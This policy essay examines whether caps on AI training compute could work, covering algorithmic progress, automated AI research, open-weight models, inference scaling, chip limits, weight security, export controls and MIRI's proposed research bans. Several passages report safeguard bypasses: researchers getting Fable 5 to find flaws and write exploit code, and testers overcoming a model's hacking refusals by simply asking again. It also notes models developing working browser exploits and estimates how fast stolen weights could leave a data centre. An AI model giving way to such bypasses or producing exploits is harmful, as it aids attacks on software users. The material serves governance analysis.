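The history of the transformer is consistent with both the MIT results and Barnett's, although the two seem contradictory at first. Researchers invented the transformer with very little compute, so a cap on run size would not have prevented the invention. But developers needed a great deal of compute to get the most out of it, so a cap would have limited their gains. If training runs had stayed at their 2017 size, the transformer would have saved a factor of about 77 in compute instead of 352.

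A cap could also make good ideas harder to recognise, because some methods that would work well in large runs may look useless or harmful in small ones. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, offered little benefit in the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but became important once models grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

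Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies automated AI research, doubts that researchers need such large tests. He argues that they can try a method at several small sizes and extrapolate, and that progress has not slowed even though very few organisations can afford a frontier run. Josephson replies that leading companies now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right under MIRI's cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by 2026 standards but about 25,000 times larger than all the published transformer experiments combined, so researchers could still test many ideas at a useful scale.

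The research organisation Forethought has calculated what the MIT results would mean for a fixed cap. On the figures in the first version of those results, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 while training runs grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. At that slower rate, better methods would take about seven years, instead of four, to make training under a cap 100 times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap on run size would work better than MIRI assumed, and that governments would have less need to ban research.

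This strengthens the case for a cap, but it is unclear by how much. The calculation is for runs a million times smaller than MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rate could differ at that scale. Most of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the transformer, a one-time change. Without another such invention, progress at constant compute could be much slower than a doubling every 13 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which methods help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Its model amounts to

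capability = *T* × min(*A*, *T*)

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the methods. If *T* is 10 and *A* rises from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100. After that, better methods add nothing until *T* rises too. In such a world, a cap that never changed would eventually stop progress altogether.

Not all real methods are like this, and a cap would give researchers a reason to look for the exceptions. The same paper suggests that under a lasting limit, researchers might keep getting better at small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Data may be a promising source of such methods. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. Epoch AI says models improved over the past year although training compute hardly grew, and it thinks better data explains this more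 easily than scale does.

Methods that need large runs would also remain known while a cap kept anyone from using them. A state that left the agreement after ten years could apply everything researchers had learned in the meantime to its first large run, much as a navy can load stored warheads onto missiles that had been carrying fewer than they could hold. The longer the cap had lasted, the larger the jump in capability that run might produce.

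### When AI systems do the research

Past rates of progress depended on a fast-growing number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the staff of AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. Companies cannot keep hiring people at that pace for long, but they could add AI systems that do research instead.

Whether progress would then speed up or die away depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r* (not the yearly rate *r* used above). Each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1.5, efficiency rises 2.8-fold, so the same chips can do 2.8 times as much AI research, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides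 of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that AI systems have not yet raised productivity enough to start such an acceleration, but that the newest ones are probably getting close.

The evidence on whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion is mixed. According to the same paper, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause one if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Epoch AI points out that earlier studies assumed methods improve 3-fold a year, and that a higher figure would make an explosion more likely. But those studies also credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that would make an explosion less likely. The review leans against an explosion, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a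 year at about 15%. With that improvement, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what takes 10²⁹ today.

A cap on single training runs is a weak defence against this danger. A company with a million H100s could complete about 2,600 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every month without breaking such a cap. If it used half its chips to run AI researchers and half for their experiments, it could still complete about 1,300. Barnett's most compute-intensive innovation took less than half the compute of one such run. The cap would limit the size of each experiment but not the number of experiments or researchers.

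A cap on total compute limits both AI researchers and their experiments, because they share the same chips. If the company had only 100,000 H100s, it could run a tenth as many researchers and 130 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Better methods would loosen this limit too, but more for the researchers than for large experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better methods have reduced the cost of a given score on a science test about 3-fold a year for open-weight models. If that continued, the same chips could run three times as many AI researchers each year, but no more experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP. A growing number of researchers would then be waiting for a fixed number of large experiments. They could design smaller ones, and how well that works depends on how many good methods can be identified at small scale.

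Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap the share of compute that goes to research on capabilities would limit AI researchers in the same way. But an AI system designing a new training method performs inference, just like one answering a customer's questions. To enforce the cap, an inspector would have to know what the system was working on, and a device that only detects training would not detect this research.

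## What does a cap on training do about models that already exist?

A cap on training applies only to future runs, so it doesn't restrict the use of existing weights. Anyone can download published weights. Companies keep others on their own servers and sell access to them, and thieves or foreign intelligence services may hold undetected copies.

Some published models took more computing power to train than the strictest proposed cap, MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, would allow. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three Chinese open-weight models from December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 scores 148, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. MIRI's cap would forbid anyone from repeating these training runs, but people could keep using the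 models. For some time, the best models they could download would probably be better than any new model they could lawfully train from scratch. Whether the cap would hold capabilities at that level depends on how much people can improve an existing model without a forbidden training run.

### Further training

In 2026, the information company Thomson Reuters tried to bring an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B from the Chinese company Alibaba, up to the frontier by training it further. According to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and never more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The model's average score on the team's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Chen, Parker and colleagues claim that this made up for as much as seven months of progress at the best-funded AI companies.

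The score on a test of legal work rose from 70.6 to 85.7, but the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The company chose tests that suited its business, so the seven-month figure may not apply to the abilities that worry governments most.

A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100. Running at half speed for three weeks, 368 B200s could perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of what the three Chinese models took. The chips probably did less, because this kind of training leaves them idle much of the time. The project cost about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The final run accounted for about 1% of that, and know-how for much of the rest.

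The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi spent more on the training itself. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that $2.6 million of reinforcement learning raised the score of its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a programming test. For a smaller version, $0.9 million of reinforcement learning raised the score from 48.7 to 65.7. Both scores rose steadily as spending increased.

The reinforcement learning cost more than half as much as pre-training. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost a little over $4 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its 8-bit speed. Reinforcement learning's share of compute may grow, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share rises with the total budget.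 That estimate comes from models with at most two billion weights, so it may not hold for much larger ones.

MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would probably have blocked Xiaomi's run. At $2 an hour, $2.6 million pays for 1.3 million H100 hours, and the run would have exceeded the limit if the chips averaged more than about 1% of their top speed. Scores improved throughout the run, so the limit would still have allowed part of the gain. An agreement would also have to count successive runs on the same model together, or a developer could get the rest of the gain by splitting the training into several runs.

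Developers can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it instead of training a new one from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) assumes that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and suggests halving the American and European thresholds for models made this way. MIRI's draft would count all such training towards the post-training limit. This closes the loophole in principle, but it would be hard to enforce because a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could exceed that limit.

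### Distillation

Distillation takes much less compute. Suppose a developer uses MiMo-V2.6-Pro to generate ten billion tokens of answers, then trains a model with nine billion weights on them. Generating the answers takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training on them takes 5.4 × 10²⁰. The total is less than one five-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and about one-seventh of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval.

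Xiaomi has published a distilled model of this size, along with the tasks, grading programs and software for training it further. Xiaomi says reinforcement learning then improved the small model on a range of tasks. A developer who uses this package gets both the model's weights and some of Xiaomi's know-how.

Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because it needs a stronger model to learn from and usually cannot surpass that model. Under a cap, distillation would therefore do more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones. It could still transfer abilities from a closed model to an open one, because the answers a company sells can be used for distillation. It also moves abilities onto cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, although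 better training methods and data also contributed.

### More compute for each answer

A user can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for what this is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

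If someone takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and spends 10,000 times the usual compute (four orders of magnitude more) on each answer, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That takes it from MIRI's cap most of the way to Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ without any further training. The thresholds that governments have adopted would not cover this change either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the European, American and British thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

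The rule overstates what most users could achieve today. Ord points out that many techniques plateau, after which more compute adds nothing. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) may have observed such a plateau in a simulated attack on a company network. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

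Post-training can raise the level at which gains from extra inference plateau. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that extra inference did little for earlier language models and that reinforcement learning made language models better at using it. An existing model may therefore gain more from extra inference in a year's time, once somebody has trained it further.

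Even very long attempts take little computing power or money. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro processed 100 million tokens, it would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the number used in its pre-training. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had developed attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

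### How far the published models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three months to most of a year. Epoch AI put it at three months on average in October 2025. By May 2026 it estimated four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the newsletter Interconnects in July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, had narrowed a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

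The gap appears wider in some areas that matter for security. AISI found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

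Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap nearly twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. It also warns that private tests may understate the models' abilities. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty software can lower the scores.

When open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, there is little time to agree on a cap after a dangerous model appears. Suppose a company releases such a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. A cap that took effect the previous summer, before either training run, could prevent both. A cap in March might still stop the open-weight developer, but the company would keep its model. By August, anyone could have a copy of the open-weight model. The SALT talks took from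 1969 to 1972 to produce their first limits on offensive missiles, several times as long as the six-month gap.

A late cap also would not keep the company's own weights private. It forbids new training runs, so unless other rules covered release and security, the company could still publish its model, or a thief could steal and publish it. AISI stresses that after publication, the developer can no longer monitor users or keep the model's safeguards in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again.

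### The chips needed to run copies

The best reply to all this is that weights can't be run without chips, so a government that cannot recover a stolen model can still limit how many copies the thief runs and how fast they work. Ord adds that stolen weights are less valuable if the model needs more inference, because the thief must pay for the computing behind every answer. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

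MiMo-V2.6-Pro shows what such a limit would have to achieve. It has 1.02 trillion weights, and Xiaomi trained it to work with each weight stored in four bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up 510 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven can hold the weights, and a standard machine has eight.

Running more copies of a model does not take proportionally more chips, because many copies can share one set of weights. Each copy needs its own memory only for the text it is working on. The dimensions Xiaomi gives for the model imply about 2.6 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, if each stored number takes one byte. Eight H100s have 130 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for 50 copies working on texts of that length. Larger groups of chips are more efficient because the weights take up a smaller share of their memory.

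| H100s sharing one set of weights | Copies they can run at once | H100s needed for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 300 | 5,300 |
| 64 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

An H100 can read its entire memory about 40 times a second, and when the memory is full, the chips must read nearly all of it for every new token. Each copy would therefore write about 40 tokens a second, somewhat faster than people read. These are estimates from the design of the model and the chip. A real service would need more chips, because software also takes up memory and chips sometimes sit idle. Texts of a million tokens would need about ten times as much working memory.

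Running one copy thus takes eight H100s, but running 100,000 copies takes only several thousand, because copies can share chips. If each copy needed its own eight, 100,000 would take 800,000. A limit on chips still makes a large difference, but a much smaller one than it would if copies couldn't share them.

Under MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, a small group could run at most about 300 copies of a model. To run 100,000, the group would need more than 330 separate clusters of that size, which would cost around $170 million at $500,000 each. Purchases on that scale would be hard to hide from a good chip register.

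Satellites would be less help, because a site with 3,600 H100s draws only around 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably. Counting chips at declared sites would not be enough either. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could run about 280,000 copies of this model, and its owner could switch from an approved model to a forbidden one without adding a chip, so inspectors would have to know which model was running.

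### Harms that take many copies and harms that take one

A chip cap helps most against harms that take many copies of a model, such as those from automated AI research. If a thief ran 300 copies on 16 H100s, a job that 100,000 copies could finish in a day would take about eleven months, even if the copies divided it perfectly. The thief would also have no chips left for experiments. Against these harms, a cap on unmonitored chips could do much of what controlling the weights would have done, because the thief would be too slow to matter.

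The same applies to a mass cyberattack in which AI systems break into thousands of networks at once and adapt to each one. It applies less well to a single flaw in widely used software. Each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox took only about $1,000 of computing, and once a program for exploiting a flaw exists, criminals can copy and use it without running the model again. A chip cap would limit the number of intrusions that require running a model, but would do little against a single exploit that works everywhere.

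One copy of a model may be enough to give advice on making a biological or chemical weapon. At 40 tokens a second, a copy running on eight H100s can write 100,000 tokens of instructions and answers in about 40 minutes. Ord's point about the cost of inference does not help much here. Even if the model could solve the hard parts only by making 10,000 attempts of that length and picking the best, 50 copies running on the same eight H100s could make them all in less than six days. A cap low enough to prevent this would have to cover single machines in universities and ordinary companies, and eventually home computers if a consumer graphics card could run an equally capable model a year later. A chip cap therefore cannot replace control of the weights for this kind of harm.

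Scher and colleagues warn that governments would also have to control inference once a model exists that is catastrophically dangerous to run. They say the same of a model that could do a substantial part of AI research on its own, because it might find methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

Nobody has a proven way to enforce such controls against a government. Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring, checking or restricting inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he judges none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Many also require a cloud company or developer between the user and the model, so they don't work when a user runs downloaded weights on private hardware.

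*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. Its most promising suggestion is to keep the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. This could work for a model that a company still holds, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

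## Can weights and know-how be limited directly?

The best time to control a model's weights is while its developer still holds every copy. A government can then require the developer to guard the weights, or forbid it to publish them or send them abroad. Know-how is already spread among thousands of people, so a government could limit it only by forbidding researchers to study certain things.

### Security and publication

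Weight files are so large that a developer can make them harder to steal over a network by limiting how fast data leaves its data centre. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes such limits in its security measures. The limit can't be too low, because answers to customers leave by the same route. If a data centre runs 100,000 copies of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, each producing 40 tokens a second at two bytes per token, the answers add up to 8 megabytes a second. A thief using all of that capacity would get the 510-gigabyte file out in about 18 hours, while one using only 1% of it to avoid notice would need 74 days. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the file onto a disk and carrying it out.

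Good security protects a developer's weights from thieves but gives a rival state no assurance, because the developer can still make as many copies as it likes. Outsiders also can't see how well a developer guards its weights, and a developer that showed foreign inspectors its defences would help them plan a theft.

A ban on publishing weights is easier to check, because anyone can see when a model appears online. But by then people have downloaded it, so the check only identifies who broke the ban. A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to publish, and several of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

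The United States has so far avoided such a ban. In 2024 *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict them immediately. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the finished scheme apparently left out open-weight models. Officials were still considering whether to add them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

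### The export control of January 2025

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, adopted a control on model weights as part of a rule that mainly dealt with chips. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that advanced models might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

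According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their owners would have needed a licence to send the weights to any other country. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not have received them. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies based in the most trusted group of countries could have stored the weights elsewhere abroad, in data centres with strict physical and computer security.

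The rule exempted open-weight models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also did not cover any model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published one. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have risen to that level. Companies therefore did not have to guard a model when a better one was free to download, but only if compute was a good guide to quality. Publishing a model as efficient as Kimi K2.5 would not have raised the threshold, even if the model had matched some of the closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

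To limit weights, regulators had to decide which ones were dangerous, and they based that decision on training compute. The control would therefore have weakened as methods improved, much as a compute cap does.

It never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration was withdrawing the whole rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-tier.

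A year later, the Commerce Department had still not formally repealed the rule, so the United States had a control on weights that it did not enforce. The department acknowledged that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In May 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, decided that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule. The department should therefore have submitted the announcement to Congress, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

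### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It had given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using two of its models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of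 this kind.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter.

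Anthropic then trained a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

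The episode showed that a government can stop the public from using a model within hours if one company holds the weights. The same order would have done little to stop people from using an open-weight model. The actual order also left the weights in place, so Anthropic could restore the service on 1 July. During the shutdown, the Chinese government could have confirmed that Fable 5 was no longer available to the public, but it could not have confirmed that everyone in the United States had stopped running it.

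### Why a rival cannot count weights

An agreement could require each country to declare its models. Inspectors could then record a digital fingerprint of each one and check that declared copies matched. They could not find copies that the owner had not declared. A company could copy a file to a disk one day and delete the original in front of witnesses the next. Warheads in storage were also hard to count, but a country needed a factory and fissile material to make another one.

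The closest substitute is to check which weights are running on known chips. That could limit the use of a forbidden model, but it would work only as well as the chip inspections that a compute cap also depends on.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using the published ones. The draft therefore limits further training of all these models instead of trying to confiscate them. Its other direct limits apply to research.

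### What the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steadily improving methods would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers. Second, a sudden jump in progress could undermine the agreement with little warning. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at a 3-fold annual rate. Third, an approach other than today's neural networks might need far fewer chips. They point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

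Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across scattered sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would divide restricted research into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others do it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The office could change these boundaries as the technology changed.

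The ban on chip research protects the inspections. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. A new way to make chips might also let a country build them outside the monitored factories.

### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Article IX would make each country responsible for its own researchers. A national agency would stay in contact with people who work in fields close to the forbidden research, explain the rules and punish violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from both countries, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that might do forbidden work. Officials from a researcher's own government could attend the interviews.

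Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They extrapolated their figure of 5,000 for the leading companies from the 2,708 names credited on six model reports. The last column of the table assumes two interviews per person per year and 200 interviews per interviewer.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
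|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million, as an example | 100,000 |

Either superpower could easily afford to interview the first three groups. The last group contains the people who could learn to do this research, and no agency could usefully question them all. The count also leaves out AI systems that do research, which have no employment records and won't report the organization using them.

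The draft relies on whistleblowers to expose what interviews miss. Countries would have to offer them and their families asylum, protect them from retaliation and treat any secrecy clause in their contracts as void. Officials could follow up credible tips with up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

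The draft also uses the compute limits to check on research. To train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

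This is the most precise check in the plan, but it applies more to using a discovery than to making one. Runs too small for anyone to inspect would have been enough to develop most of the innovations that Barnett studied, though researchers could not then have used those innovations openly in a larger model.

### What nuclear secrecy prevented

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made all information about building nuclear weapons or producing fissile material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless a government commission decided to release it. This "born secret" doctrine covers private citizens as well as officials, and the Act provides for fines and prison.

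The Act did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had already passed on from the American project. British scientists had also worked on that project. The Act cut them off from further American information, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

Government researchers also found that secrecy offered limited protection. In the mid-1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a workable design in less than three years. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates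 the right to free speech.

Secrecy probably did delay some countries and make sophisticated warheads harder to copy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of controls on fissile material. The Livermore physicists had a design but no plutonium, so they could not have made a bomb. This is encouraging for a plan that combines research limits with chip controls. But better methods reduce the need for chips, so secrecy would have to work better for AI than it did for the bomb. It would also start from a worse position, because private companies around the world already hold much of today's AI know-how and have published a good deal of it, while most nuclear know-how in 1946 came from a guarded government project.

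Cryptography may be the closer parallel, since it is also mathematics and software that private researchers can develop. The United States treated it as a munition until 1996 and issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. Strong encryption spread around the world anyway, partly because people could copy the programs.

### Objections and MIRI's replies

A ban on publishing or teaching ideas restricts freedom of inquiry even if no one goes to prison. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it here as a necessary exception. They point to the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous genetic experiments. Asilomar is a better precedent for voluntary restraint in a small field than for a worldwide ban under which researchers could face severe penalties.

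Interviews, employment records and embedded auditors would also give governments new ways to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting them by law, making their use transparent and putting several countries in charge. Their main reply is that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This persuades only those who think superintelligence is fairly likely without the agreement, since anyone who thinks it is remote will see little benefit to justify the surveillance.

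Research on safety and on civilian uses would suffer too. The draft allows exceptions for safety tests and some civilian uses, and Scher and colleagues expect negligible harm outside AI. That seems optimistic for the ban on advances in chip-making, since they note that some of the same processes make smartphone chips. Safety research poses a harder problem. They want the halt to last until researchers have shown for years that they can make AI systems reliably pursue human goals. Those researchers would have to work with existing models and small new ones, and a discovery about how models learn might also make models more capable. Others hope that more advanced AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that such a system might be untrustworthy or not clever enough, and that building it is part of the danger.

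The objection they answer least fully is that nobody can prove an idea is absent. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A research ban can still be useful without catching everyone, because most scientists want legal, paid work. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year and a ban cut research effort to 10% of its former level, the upper end of Scher's guess. Better methods would then take about 21 years, instead of two, to weaken a cap on computing power by a factor of ten. This assumes that progress falls in proportion to effort, which it may not. The ban would also fail where it matters most if a government secretly kept its best researchers at work.

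### Do compute caps need other limits?

Some researchers think a compute cap can work for a useful period with few or no limits on research. Forethought makes the strongest case for this, arguing that a cap on run size would also hold back methods that help only in large runs. Larsen and Dean would accept a delay of about a year, which governments could use to prepare something more durable. On this view, an imperfect limit that inspectors can check is better than a research ban that they mostly can't check.

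MIRI holds that compute caps need research limits, because a halt might last decades and even slow progress in methods would defeat a fixed cap over that time. Scher and colleagues might accept much of Forethought's argument for a five-year delay and still reject it for a halt of that length. The two sides also disagree about how much methods would improve if large training runs stopped, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

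A third group would rather regulate dangerous capabilities or activities. Fist and colleagues would restrict only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and OpenAI's proposed limits depend on what models can do. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Supporters of such rules can argue that it is wrong to forbid an amount of computing, because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless.

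Direct limits need a test of danger that the parties accept, and the Fable 5 dispute shows how hard that is even within one country. The government treated the Amazon finding as grounds for an emergency order, while the company called it routine defensive work. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such findings by how much ability the user gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. It is drafting the scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A common score could settle some disputes about released models, but rival governments would also have to agree on it and let each other test models they would rather keep secret.
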